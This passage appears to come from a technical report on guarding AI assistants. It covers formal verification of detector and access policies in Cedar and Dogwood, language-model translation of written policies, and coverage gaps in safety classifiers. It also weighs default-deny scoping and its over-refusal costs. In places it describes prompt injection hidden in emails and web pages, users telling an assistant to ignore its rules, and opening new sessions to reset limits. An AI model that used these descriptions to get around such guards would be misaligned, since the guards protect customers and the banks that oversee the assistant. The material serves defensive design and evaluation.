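The bank uses the solver to check whether *s* AND *R* can be true. This formula is true when *s* and *j* are both true, so the solver returns that combination as a counterexample. A customer in crisis who tells the assistant to ignore its rules might well set off both detectors.

Random testing would probably miss this. If the two detectors fire independently, both fire on about 25 of the bank's million daily messages, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 2.5 percent chance of including any of them.

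The bank then moves the security rule below the crisis rule, which changes the condition for a bare refusal to

*R* = NOT *s* AND (*j* OR *D*).

Now *s* AND *R* requires *s* to be both true and false, so no combination satisfies it. The property holds for all 2³⁰ combinations of detector results, including those no customer has produced.

The solver needs constraints that exclude impossible combinations of detector results. For example, if one rule uses the self-harm detector with a threshold of 0.5 and another uses a threshold of 0.9, a score that passes 0.9 also passes 0.5. Without that constraint, the solver could return a counterexample in which the score passes only the higher threshold, and an employee would waste time on it.

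The bank could also write the policy in Cedar by treating each possible reply as an action to permit or forbid. A single rule that forbids a bare refusal when the self-harm flag is true would then guarantee the property, and no permit from another department could override it. But the policy might deny every reply for some combination of flags, and the application would still have to send something. If its programmer made "Sorry, I can't help with that" the fallback, the customer would get a bare refusal from code that the proof doesn't cover.

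So the bank also has to prove that at least one suitable reply is permitted for every combination. The complete-denial check can't prove this, because it finds only request types that the policy always denies. The bank would have to build its own query on top of Cedar's compiler, which AWS encourages developers to do.

This proof covers only the rules for combining the detectors' results. If the bank receives about 33 messages a day about self-harm and its detector misses 10 percent, about three customers a day have no flag. The proof is still correct, but it only concerns customers with a flag, so these three can still get a bare refusal if another detector fires. The proof also doesn't help if a detector crashes and the software records "false", as Bhowmik's early code did with failed calls. It rules out one cause of harm, a mistake in combining the results, and the bank has to measure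 the others.

### Dogwood: detector scores and session history

AWS has since combined detectors and access rules in one product. Its AgentCore gateway sits between an agent and its tools and checks every tool call against a policy. Cedar evaluates each call separately, so it can limit a single refund but can't require that a supervisor approved the refund earlier. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* describes Dogwood, the language AWS released in summer 2026 to remove this restriction. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and Dogwood keeps Cedar's conventions that nothing is allowed without a permit and that a forbid always overrides a permit.

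AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives example rules for a retail bank's customer-service agent. One rule forbids the agent from filing a dispute if a detector finds a US Social Security number in the description with a confidence of at least 0.2. Another forbids refunds above $500 unless a supervisor approved a refund for the same charge within the last 30 minutes. The refund rule uses a temporal condition, which depends on what happened earlier in the session.

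AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced on June 17 that customers in five regions can use conditions on detector scores. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* explains that developers previously had to request a score and compare it with a threshold in their own code. The conditions also work with other companies' detectors. EconoTimes' *Check Point Integrates AI Security Checks With Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point now offers checks for prompt attacks, moderated content, personal data and unknown links.

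Temporal conditions don't work with Cedar's analysis tools. If a policy set contains one, the bank can't run the four checks, the comparison between versions, or any proof it has written itself. AWS gives this as the reason for making Dogwood a separate language. The published warning covers only temporal conditions, but conditions on detector scores also go beyond plain Cedar, so Cedar's tools can't process them as written. The bank could replace each score comparison with an unknown true or false value and analyse the result, as in the self-harm proof.

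A bank that needs temporal conditions can keep some of its proofs by analysing its plain Cedar rules separately. If it proves that these rules forbid every transfer to a sanctioned account, no temporal rule can allow one, because a forbid overrides any permit. But a proof that customers can always report a stolen card may not hold once temporal rules are added, since one of them could forbid some reports.

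Without proofs, people who write temporal rules have to watch for subtle mistakes. In an AWS example, an agent has a limit of $5,000 on its total transfers and requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three go through. A version that differs by one word adds up requested transfers instead and denies the third.

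Callers can also get around a session limit by starting a new session, which resets every count. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can look back at most 24 hours and only within one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. If the limit is three refunds per session, a customer who can open ten sessions can get thirty refunds.

### Turning a written policy into rules

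Most companies already have their policies written in ordinary language, and several systems use a language model to translate them into formal rules. A solver can then check the rules, but not whether they mean the same as the original sentences.

AWS's tool first splits a document into rules and sets aside those it can't express in Dogwood. It can't translate "act in the customer's best interest", because that isn't a condition on any action, or "no wire transfers on bank holidays", because Dogwood has no holiday calendar. A language model translates the rest, and the tool runs each result through Dogwood's compiler, which checks the grammar and confirms that every name exists. If there are errors, the tool sends them back to the language model, which tries again.

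This makes misreadings easy. In one example, the bank's document limits the total "transferred" in 12 hours without specifying whether failed transfers count, and the tool counts them. AWS warns that its checks don't confirm that a policy means what its author intended, and tells customers to compare each rule with the sentence it came from. It publishes no figures on how often the translation is right. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that automated reasoning also looks for Cedar rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

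#### A medical policy in Cedar

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system that translates written policies into Cedar rules. One language model writes the rules, Cedar's own tools check them for errors and contradictions, and another language model compares them with the original text. The team tried the system on an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. Other researchers had already written code by hand for 23 of those rules.

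Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded agent runs through the new rules. On non-malicious tasks, the rules blocked 94 to 100 percent of runs in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record. They present this high block rate as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-written ones, and that is plausible. The benchmark had no safety policy when the agents ran, and the two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate who the patient is and to get confirmation before writing.

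But a translation that wrongly blocked every write would score just as well, so the test can't show that the translation is faithful. It also can't show whether an agent could work under these rules, since a recorded agent can't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation. The results are also inconsistent with the paper's claim that the rules can't block a run without a write. In one condition, the rules blocked 173 of 300 runs, and 94 of those only read data. This suggests that the rules restrict reading much more than the team realised.

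#### ActGov's search for gaps and conflicts

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, put a solver inside the translation loop. Their system describes each tool call with a fixed set of facts, such as whether the task allows this tool and whether an argument came from an untrusted source. A language model proposes rules over these facts. The solver then searches all possible values for a case that the rules handle in a way that breaks a stated security requirement:

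there is a record *r* and a decision *v* such that *r* is valid, the policy gives *v* for *r*, and *v* violates the requirement.

If the solver finds a case that exposes a gap or a conflict in the rules, the language model revises them. The system deploys the rules only when the solver proves that no such case exists.

The team tested ActGov on attacks that hide instructions in emails and web pages the agent reads. On the AgentDyn benchmark, at most 0.7 percent of attacks succeeded with ActGov, compared with 3.6 to 11.1 percent without a defence. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. The rules also stopped some legitimate work, reducing the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that agents completed by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

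The solver checks only security requirements, so rules can pass and still leave the agent nearly useless. With rules developed on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded on AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 10 percent of ordinary tasks, against 77 percent without a defence. Rules that a language model wrote in five rounds without human review allowed between 28 and 53 percent of tasks to be completed. The main version, which had ten rounds and human review, allowed 60 percent with the same agent. A bank using this method would also need to give the solver requirements such as "a logged-in customer can always check their balance".

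ActGov has the same limit as the bank's proof. A language model fills in some of the facts at run time, including where an argument came from. If the model records an attacker's account number as the user's choice, ActGov applies its rules correctly to false information.

#### How often extracted rules are broken

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on translation errors. Its system uses a language model to turn each sentence of a policy into a rule five times, using a fixed list of conditions. A simple program without a solver then checks whether each rule could work at all, and the system keeps the rules that most of the attempts produced.

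The team applied it to the written policies of two simulated customer-service agents, one for an airline and one for a shop. They measured violations of separate human-written rules as a share of the calls in which the agent changed something.

| | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules from five attempts | 79 | 53 |
| Candidates that could not work as written | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |
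| Rules in the final policy | 10 | 5 |
| Violations without the policy | 66.3% | 30.8% |
| Violations with the policy | 2.6% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed without the policy | 39.2% | 52.4% |
| Tasks completed with the policy | 47.6% | 50.2% |

Most of the reduction from 79 candidates to 10 rules came from merging duplicates, but some of the candidates were seriously broken. The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users, until the user was authenticated, so no customer could have got past the first step. A larger, more capable model made similar mistakes, including one rule that would have refused every call to the airline's tools.

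A rule can also pass the structural checks and mean the opposite of the original policy. A telephone company's policy told the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the language model produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue. This rule passed the structural checks. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule on recorded conversations that had ended well, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition would have refused none of 44 calls to another tool, so they could remove only the part of the rule that covered payment requests.

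The finished rules rarely refused something that the hand-written rules allowed. On recorded conversations, the two sets agreed on all 228 of the airline refusals and on 153 of the shop's 159. Omissions were a bigger problem, since 21 of the shop's 40 remaining violations involved two sentences that the translation had left out.

Ambiguity in the policies is part of the difficulty. The airline's agent has to get the customer's confirmation before making changes. Of the unprotected agent's changes, 66.3 percent were violations if every change needs its own "yes", but 36.8 percent were if one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together. Writing a formal rule requires choosing one reading, and only the policy's owner can decide which is right.

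The program checks each rule separately, so two rules can both pass and still block each other. Suppose one of the bank's rules blocks identity checks until the customer has a case number, and another blocks opening a case until the customer has passed an identity check. Then neither step can happen. A solver that checks one request at a time would miss this too, because each request would be allowed if the other had already succeeded.

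These studies measure how many calls the rules block, how many attacks they stop, and how many rules are broken or missing. None has people compare a large sample of translated rules with the original sentences, which would measure faithfulness most directly. Until someone does, a bank should treat a translated policy as a draft for its compliance staff to read.

### Changing a policy safely

Once a policy works, the main risk is that a later change breaks it. Cedar Analysis compares the old and new versions of a policy and gives one of four results for each type of request: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning each version allows something the other doesn't. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives this kind of comparison as one reason NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its software for confining agents.

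Suppose the bank raises its refund limit from $2,500 to $3,000. The result should be "more permissive" for refunds and "equivalent" for everything else. If transfers also change, the author has made a mistake. But the expected result doesn't prove that the change is right, because refunds would still be "more permissive" if the author had also deleted a condition that limits them to business hours. It is better to have the solver check whether the new version allows anything that the old one denied, other than refunds between $2,500 and $3,000 during business hours. If the answer is no, the change allows nothing beyond what the bank intended.

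The same comparison works for the assistant's detector rules. The solver can look for a combination of detector results that leads to a different reply than before. It can't detect the effect of a new threshold or an updated detector, because neither changes the rules. It would correctly report the old and new rules as equivalent even if thousands of customers got different replies.

For those changes, the bank can run the new version in log-only mode, which records what the policy would have done without doing it. AgentCore has this mode, and AWS suggests using it for temporal rules before enforcing them. After a day, the bank would know how many of a million messages would get a different reply, and employees could read a sample. Replaying old conversations, as Yu and colleagues did, gives a similar estimate before the new rules run on live traffic.

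Log-only mode can't show what happens after a refusal. A customer might rephrase the question, and an agent might try another tool or ask for the approval it lacks. Log-only mode also covers only the messages that arrive during the trial, so it can miss rare combinations of detector results, which the solver does cover.

Changing a temporal rule also affects customers in the middle of a conversation. AgentCore ends every open session that uses the rules, and the next request in each returns an error. The new session starts with an empty history, so a customer who passed an identity check five minutes ago has to repeat it. A bank would do better to make such changes at night.

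## Harmful requests that no detector was built for

A solver can check the bank's rules for every combination of detector results, including the one in which no detector fires. Most ordinary questions produce that combination, and so does a harmful message of a kind nobody considered when choosing the 30 detectors. The rules treat both the same way, applying the bank's default, which is to answer.

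### The overall miss rate

A policy's overall miss rate is an average of its miss rates for each kind of harm, weighted by how common each kind is. If harm *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of all harmful messages, and the policy misses a share *m*ᵢ of those, the overall rate is

*M* = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*m*ₖ.

For a harm without a detector, *m* is close to 100 percent. A few of the harmful messages set off an unrelated detector, but the calculation below ignores them.

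So far, the example has assumed that each of the bank's 1,000 daily harmful messages falls under one of its 30 detectors. Suppose instead that 100 of them are of kinds that no detector was built for.

| Miss rate of every detector | Covered messages missed | Uncovered messages missed | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 19% |
| 5% | 45 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 14.5% |
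| 0% | 0 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 10% |

Halving the misses of all 30 detectors would be a huge project, and it would lower the overall miss rate by less than a quarter. No amount of tuning can bring that rate below 10 percent. One new detector with a 10 percent miss rate would catch just as many additional harmful messages, 45 a day, if it covered half of the harmful requests that no existing detector was built for. It would also refuse about 4,300 more legitimate customers a day, but lowering 30 thresholds to halve the misses would probably lead to even more wrongful refusals.

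In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) split a model's accuracy the same way, into a part for situations with enough training examples and a part for the rest. They also suggest weighting each situation by how serious a mistake would be. If an uncovered message does five times as much harm as a covered one, the bank's policy lets through 42 percent of all harm, and halving the detectors' misses only reduces that to 39 percent.

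The bank could easily overlook this. If it tests its detectors only on examples of the 30 harms they were built for, it will measure a miss rate of 10 percent and leave out the other 9 percentage points.

A broad classifier can cover part of the gap. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* tested a classifier on topics left out of its training. Performance dropped notably only for copyright violations, and the classifier still recognised 62.2 percent of those. If a broad classifier caught 62 of the bank's 100 uncovered messages and nothing else, the overall miss rate would fall from 19 to 12.8 percent. This is probably optimistic, because a broad classifier wouldn't be trained on the bank's own rules.

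### How gaps arise

Some harms fall between the definitions that different teams write. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a user's emails without permission. This breaks rules for agents but may not count as harmful content or a cyberattack. At the bank, the fraud team might define scams as deception by strangers, while the compliance team covers what the bank's own staff may say. A man's request for help taking control of his elderly mother's savings would fit neither definition.

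The same researchers merged nine public safety datasets and found that similar violations had different names in different datasets. They had three language models relabel all 32,460 examples using one list of 15 categories. The models' labels differed on 12,327 examples (38 percent), either on whether the example was unsafe or on which categories it belonged to. Two departments working separately would probably also draw category boundaries in different places.

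Rules can leave gaps even when every detector works. GAVEL's rule for tax scams requires a threat, so it doesn't cover a scam that promises a refund, although another rule might. Exceptions can also cover more than intended. For example, GLiGuard's exception for refusals could exempt a reply that declines half of a request and answers the other half.

A policy can also miss harmful requests that it has a detector for, if the detector's training data left out some forms of those requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that in early tests, a guard trained only on English missed far more harmful prompts after they were translated. The first fix added translations of only the harmful prompts, which made the guard treat non-Latin writing as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The released version was trained on harmful and harmless examples in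 46 languages, but its smaller model still missed 8.7 percent of harmful prompts in a Southeast Asian group of languages, compared with 1.0 percent in a mostly European group. Messages that mix two languages are still only partly covered.

Unfamiliar sources of text are a problem within one language too. Mo and colleagues kept two of their nine datasets out of training and measured how well guards named the kinds of harm in unsafe messages. One fine-tuned guard scored 71.8 on familiar sources and 23.1 on the new ones. The team's own system, in which a router sends each message to one or more of five specialised detectors, fell less, from 72.2 to 53.0. But the router adds a possible gap, because the system treats a message as safe if the router sends it to no detector.

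Some harm is visible only across several messages. A customer might ask five reasonable questions about account recovery that together suggest an attempt to get into someone else's account. A detector that reads one message at a time has nothing to flag. *HaloGuard 1.0* handles long inputs by checking overlapping windows of text and flagging the whole input if any window looks unsafe. This finds a harmful passage in a long document but misses harm that is visible only across several windows.

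### Nineteen guards against 150 policies

The most detailed measurements of uneven coverage come from Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, a benchmark also called GuardSet-X. The team collected more than 150 real policies in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. A language model extracted over 1,000 rules from the policies and sorted them into more than 400 risk categories. Models with few safety restrictions then wrote messages that broke each rule, and each message was paired with a harmless version that differed as little as possible. The team tested 19 guards with their default settings on the resulting set of over 100,000 examples.

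The table shows the share of harmful examples that five of the guards caught.

| Guard | Social media (messaging) | Finance | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 82% | 86% | 84% | 55% | 90% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 85% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 86% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 55% | 61% | 23% | 29% | 76% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 28% | 53% | 44% | 37% | 80% |
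| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 13% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

A bank that chose Llama Guard 4 for its cybersecurity result would have no warning that the model misses three quarters of the harmful examples in education. Azure probably scores low because of a coverage gap, meaning that its default categories don't include most of these harms. Some of these products let customers add their own forbidden topics, so a careful deployment could do better than the defaults.

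High catch rates also came with more false alarms. Granite Guardian's scores on social media imply that it flagged roughly half of the harmless counterparts as well. In finance, it flagged only about 4 percent of them.

Scores differ even more between categories within one domain. On rules from Instagram, Kang and colleagues report an average F1 of 71.5 for hate speech and 27.3 for misrepresenting one's identity. (Averaging the published scores of all 19 guards gives about 64 and 24, a similar gap.) The larger version of Google's ShieldGemma scored 85.9 for harassment of protected groups, 6.5 for fraud and scams, and zero for identity misrepresentation. A bank could learn very little about how well the model catches scams from its average of 37.7 over all 23 Instagram categories.

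Newer versions of a guard can improve on some categories while getting slightly worse on others. Between the first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, the average score over those categories rose from 29.4 to 60.5, and the score for misinformation rose from 4.5 to 69.2. But the score for hate speech fell from 77.7 in the third version to 73.4 in the fourth. Anyone updating a guard in a bank of classifiers therefore has to compare results category by category.

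In code generation, 12 of 14 guards did better when they were given a conversation instead of a single message, as did 13 of 14 in cybersecurity. Giving detectors the whole conversation is therefore a plausible way to catch harm that builds up over several messages.

The guards all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may cover more. The benchmark also has gaps, because its examples are synthetic and its policies are mostly Western. The bank can still use it to get a list of harms that its own departments didn't write.

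### Coarse categories and rare cases

A detector can have a gap inside the category it covers. Suppose the bank's scam detector misses 6 percent of common scams and 86 percent of one rare type that makes up a twentieth of the total. Its overall miss rate is 10 percent, the same as for a detector that misses 10 percent of every type. The bank would notice the weakness only if it measured the miss rate for the rare type separately.

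*HaloGuard 1.0* argues for a much finer list of harms than the 9 to 14 or so categories in earlier open guards, partly to cover requests that no detector was built for. HaloGuard's policies contain 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Of the subcategories, 2,416 belong to policies on specific harms, which cover both harmful requests and similar harmless ones, and the rest cover harmless requests in general. The subcategories matter most when a language model writes the training examples. A model asked for examples of fraud tends to return a few typical kinds, while a separate request for each subcategory forces it to cover the unusual ones. Narrow subcategories also make it possible to pair a harmful request with a close harmless one, such as a request for help committing arson with a question about how investigators detect it.

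Users of the guard never see the thousands of subcategories. The model outputs one or more of 75 labels, which the software reduces to safe or unsafe. The developers use the subcategories to trace failures. The team warns that such detail risks too few examples per subcategory, inconsistent boundaries between subcategories, and wrong labels.

HaloGuard's smaller model scored at least 83.5 on each of seven public tests, while Llama Guard 4 scored as low as 51.3 on one and ShieldGemma as low as 54.3 on another. This is weak evidence for the finer list of categories, because the team didn't train a version with coarse categories for comparison, and HaloGuard's training data drew on the published training examples of several of the same tests. The list is long, but it still includes only the harms that someone thought of.

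### Looking for what is missing

A simple way to start is a table with harms in the rows and, in the columns, the detector for each and its measured miss rate under different conditions. Part of the bank's table might look like this:

| Harm | Detector | Missed in English | Missed in Spanish | Missed when spread over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scam | Scams | 10% | 35% | Not tested |
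| Threat against staff | Threats | 5% | 8% | Not tested |
| Relative taking over an account | None | 97% | Not tested | Not tested |

The rows must come from a source other than the list of detectors, or every row will have a detector. Possible sources include laws, complaints, fraud reports and other organisations' policies. The cells need measurements, because a detector's name doesn't show that it works on a particular harm. The bank should treat each cell as a gap until that cell has a test result.

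The table can't contain harms that nobody has thought of, so to find them, employees have to read messages that no detector flagged. On a typical day, about 860,000 of the bank's messages pass, including the 190 harmful ones it misses. Reviewers would have to read about 4,500 random messages for each harmful one they found, which would take 75 hours at a minute each. Even if they read 10,000 messages and found nothing harmful, as many as about 260 harmful messages could still be passing each day, at the 95 percent confidence level.

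Reviewers can find more harmful messages by starting with those that look suspicious for some other reason. Suppose the bank runs a broad guard without letting it block anything, and the guard flags 3.7 percent of the legitimate messages that pass. If it also flags 62 of the 100 harmful messages that no detector covers and half of the other 90 harmful messages, about one in 300 flagged messages would be harmful. The bank still needs to review some messages at random, because this method can't find harmful messages that the broad guard also misses.

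Reviewers also have to notice when a message doesn't fit any existing category. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) removed half the categories from several safety taxonomies and asked models whether each unsafe item fit any that remained. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini tended to force items into the remaining categories. On one text dataset, their F1 scores for spotting items outside the list were 31.8 and 35.7, compared with 63.6 for a model trained on this task. Newer models may do better, and people may too, but a review form should at least have a "none of these" option and a space to describe the message.

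A written definition of harm also helps. When the HaloGuard team reviewed some of its model's errors on public tests, it concluded that 77 percent of the apparent misses were harmless prompts with the wrong label, such as a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". The team was judging its own model by its own policy, so the figure may be too high. But without an agreed definition, the bank's reviewers would argue over whether each message they found was harmful.

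### Estimating what nobody has seen

Some kinds of harm may not appear even in a long review. Biologists have the same problem when they try to learn about uncaught species from the animals they have caught. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes a well-known case in which statisticians used the rare words in Shakespeare's plays and poems to estimate that he knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in them. It also warns that people easily mistake types they haven't observed for types that don't exist. If there were 200 equally common kinds of harm, a sample of 200 harmful messages would have a 37 percent chance of missing any particular one.

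The Good-Turing estimate uses the kinds that appear exactly once. If reviewers find *n* harmful messages, and *f*₁ kinds of harm appear only once among them, the probability that the next harmful message is of a new kind is about

*f*₁ / *n*.

To see why, suppose we remove one of the *n* messages at random. Its kind is missing from the remaining messages only if it appeared exactly once, which has probability *f*₁/*n*. The removed message stands in for the next one to arrive. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), I. J. Good published the formula in 1953 and gave Alan Turing most of the credit.

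Suppose the bank's reviewers have found 200 harmful messages that the stack let through, and 12 kinds of harm appeared only once among them. The estimate is 12/200, or 6 percent, so about 11 of the 190 harmful messages the bank misses each day would be of kinds that no reviewer has seen. The estimate doesn't show what those kinds are or how dangerous they might be.

It is also imprecise for small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − *γ*, the error is no more than

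1/*n* + 2.42 √(ln(4/*γ*)/*n*).

For 200 messages and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 36 percentage points, so the guarantee only establishes that the true share is below about 42 percent. With 10,000 messages, the margin is 5 points. These are worst-case limits and the typical error is smaller, but the bank shouldn't give much weight to a drop from 6 to 4 percent.

The formula assumes that the messages are independent random draws from the same traffic. If one person sends 50 versions of a request, a rare harm looks common and the estimate comes out too low, so the bank should count each person's attempts once. Fraud reports are not a random sample, because customers report only the harm they notice. If the bank launches a new product next month, last month's messages can't show what people will try to do with it.

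The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that leaving paraphrases in separate groups increases the number of kinds seen once, which raises the estimate. The effect can be large. When Pal and colleagues sorted 275 hospital admissions by detailed diagnosis code, about 95 percent fell under codes with fewer than five cases. For the bank, two messages should count as different kinds if catching them would take different detectors or different training examples.

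The hardest assumption to meet is that reviewers recognise harm. Finding 200 missed messages by random review would mean reading about 900,000 messages, so a language model would have to do most of the initial screening. Harmful messages that the model misclassified as ordinary questions would not be counted, so the estimate could be low even when the gap is large.

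## Refusing by default or allowing by default

The bank's assistant answers any message that sets off none of its detectors, including the 100 harmful messages a day that no detector covers. The bank could instead have the assistant answer only requests that fit its purpose. Computer security adopted this approach decades ago, mostly for systems where a program can identify each request exactly.

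### The principle and the reasons for it

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", which amounts to default-deny. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the principle to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965.

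"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) argues that refusing access by default is safer because the designers of a large system will always fail to think carefully about some of its contents. It also argues that this default makes mistakes easier to find. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to keep out someone who should have it, and that person soon reports the problem. A mistake in a rule that denies access tends to let someone in, and nobody may notice because the system appears to work normally.

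The argument about mistakes applies only to permissions that are too narrow, because one that is too broad also fails silently. Wool found overly broad rules on most of the firewalls in the first study, and no default can correct them. Saltzer and Schroeder presented their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Another of their eight principles is that protection must be easy to use, which can conflict with refusing by default.

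### Firewalls and lists of approved software

Default-deny is standard advice for firewalls. Radack (2009), in *Protecting Information Systems with Firewalls*, reports that the US standards institute NIST recommends blocking all inbound and outbound traffic that the policy doesn't expressly permit, on the grounds that the organisation doesn't need it. STIG Viewer's *The firewall must deny network communications traffic by default* (2025) sets the same requirement and rates a violation as high severity.

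The security research firm Securosis warns that refusing by default can break things and make users grumpy, for example when a game needs a blocked port. The list of permissions also needs constant work. Radack advises organisations to change their rules when they add applications or machines, and to review the whole set periodically.

Application allowlisting applies the principle to software. NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) defines an allowlist as the applications and components an organisation has authorised, and the computer runs only those. Antivirus software has the opposite default. It blocks known malware and permits everything else. NIST considers allowlisting especially suitable for large organisations that control their computers centrally. It recommends running the list in monitoring mode first, because leaving out an important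 application could disrupt people's work.

ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), a report to parliament by Australia's signals intelligence agency, reports on government bodies' use of eight security measures, including application control, the agency's term for allowlisting. Since July 2022, the government has required many of its bodies to reach level two, on a scale from zero to three, on all eight. In 2025, 22 percent of the surveyed bodies had done so, up from 15 percent in 2024 but down from 25 percent in 2023. Some of the surveyed bodies were not bound by the requirement, and the figure covers all eight measures together. Information Age's *Govt agencies fail to report cyber incidents* names application control as one of the measures on which agencies lag most. Nearly 60 percent of agencies said old technology was the main obstacle to implementing the eight.

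Fewer bodies reached the second level for application control in 2025 than in 2023, because ASD had made that level harder to reach. Attackers were increasingly using legitimate programs already present on a computer, which an allowlist may permit. The second level now also requires bodies to review their rules annually and use Microsoft's recommended blocklist of applications that attackers can misuse. ASD had years of experience with allowlisting when it added this blocklist to the allowlist. The figures measure adoption, not how many attacks either list stopped.

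### What each default does with a coverage gap

Suppose nobody at the bank has thought about relatives who try to take over an elderly customer's account. Under default-allow, the assistant helps them, and the conversation looks ordinary in the log. The bank may find out months later from a fraud report, if at all.

Now suppose the bank uses default-deny and introduces a travel card, but nobody adds it to the assistant's permitted subjects. If 1 percent of messages are about the new card, the assistant wrongly refuses up to 10,000 messages on the first day. Some customers complain, and employees can see a cluster of refusals about one product in the log. They can probably fix this mistake within a day, but it affects far more people than the first one.

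Customers using a chat assistant may complain less than Saltzer and Schroeder assume. An employee who can't open a file needed for work will call someone, but a customer who gets an unhelpful reply may just close the window. The bank therefore has to review the assistant's refusals as well as wait for complaints.

Default-deny helps with a gap only if the harmful request falls outside what the bank permits. Questions about helping an elderly parent with a bank account are a normal part of banking, so a policy that permits account questions would let the relative's request through under either default.

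### Ways to keep an assistant on its subject

An assistant that refuses by default needs some way to recognise which requests fall within its subject. The simplest is the system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) includes one for an imaginary assistant called BankHelper. It lists what the assistant may do, such as explaining how to activate a card, and what it may not, such as making transfers or giving financial advice. For anything else, it supplies a fixed reply in which the assistant apologises and says it can only help with balance inquiries, card activation and general banking questions.

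A company can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of requests to answer and requests to refuse. The restriction then becomes part of the model, so the company may have to retrain it whenever the scope changes.

A third option is a scope gate, a separate check that decides whether a request falls within the assistant's purpose before the model answers. It works like the detectors described so far, except that it detects requests the bank permits. Most gates learn from examples of both permitted and off-topic requests. Some learn from permitted requests alone, which is appealing because a bank can't collect examples of everything else people might ask.

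### An early comparison of the methods

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared several of these methods on three small open models (Mistral-7B, Granite-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). They usually trained on 2,048 requests to accept and 2,048 to reject. They then tested each method on permitted tasks, on the kinds of off-topic task used in training, and on new kinds.

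The methods included a system prompt, a probe on the model's activations, and three types of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer permitted requests and to reply "I cannot answer that" to the rest. Direct preference optimisation trains it to prefer a good reply over a bad one for each request. Circuit Breakers, a method first developed for dangerous requests, changes the model's activations. Training penalises any difference between the old and new activations on permitted requests, and penalises similarity in their direction on off-topic requests until the model can no longer answer those normally.

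The table shows results for Mistral-7B in two tests. In the first, the permitted tasks were six kinds of language work, such as summarising, and the training examples of off-topic tasks were mathematics and simple programs. The second test swapped the two groups. Each figure is an average over several kinds of task, and for some figures the results vary widely between tasks.

| Method | Language tasks wrongly refused | New off-topic tasks refused | Maths and program tasks wrongly refused | New off-topic tasks refused |
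|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference optimisation | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

Every trained method refused at least 95 percent of the kinds of off-topic tasks it had seen examples of, so that test is little help in choosing between them. On kinds they had not seen, supervised fine-tuning did worst in the first test, where its off-topic examples came from only two groups of tasks. In other experiments by Yunis and colleagues, it was the best method once the off-topic examples were diverse. Circuit Breakers did relatively better when the examples were not diverse, but small changes in training could ruin the result. The probe did well throughout, but it sometimes refused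 too many permitted requests and had trouble on smaller models.

Most methods worked with as few as 128 examples, and the team could even restrict a model to summarising news. Circuit Breakers resisted adversarial prompts better than the other methods, possibly because it changed the activations across the whole prompt, while the other two types of fine-tuning changed mainly those near the end.

A system prompt alone did badly in these tests, but the models were small and date from 2023 and 2024. Larger models follow instructions better, so the tests needed repeating with them.

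### OffTopicEval

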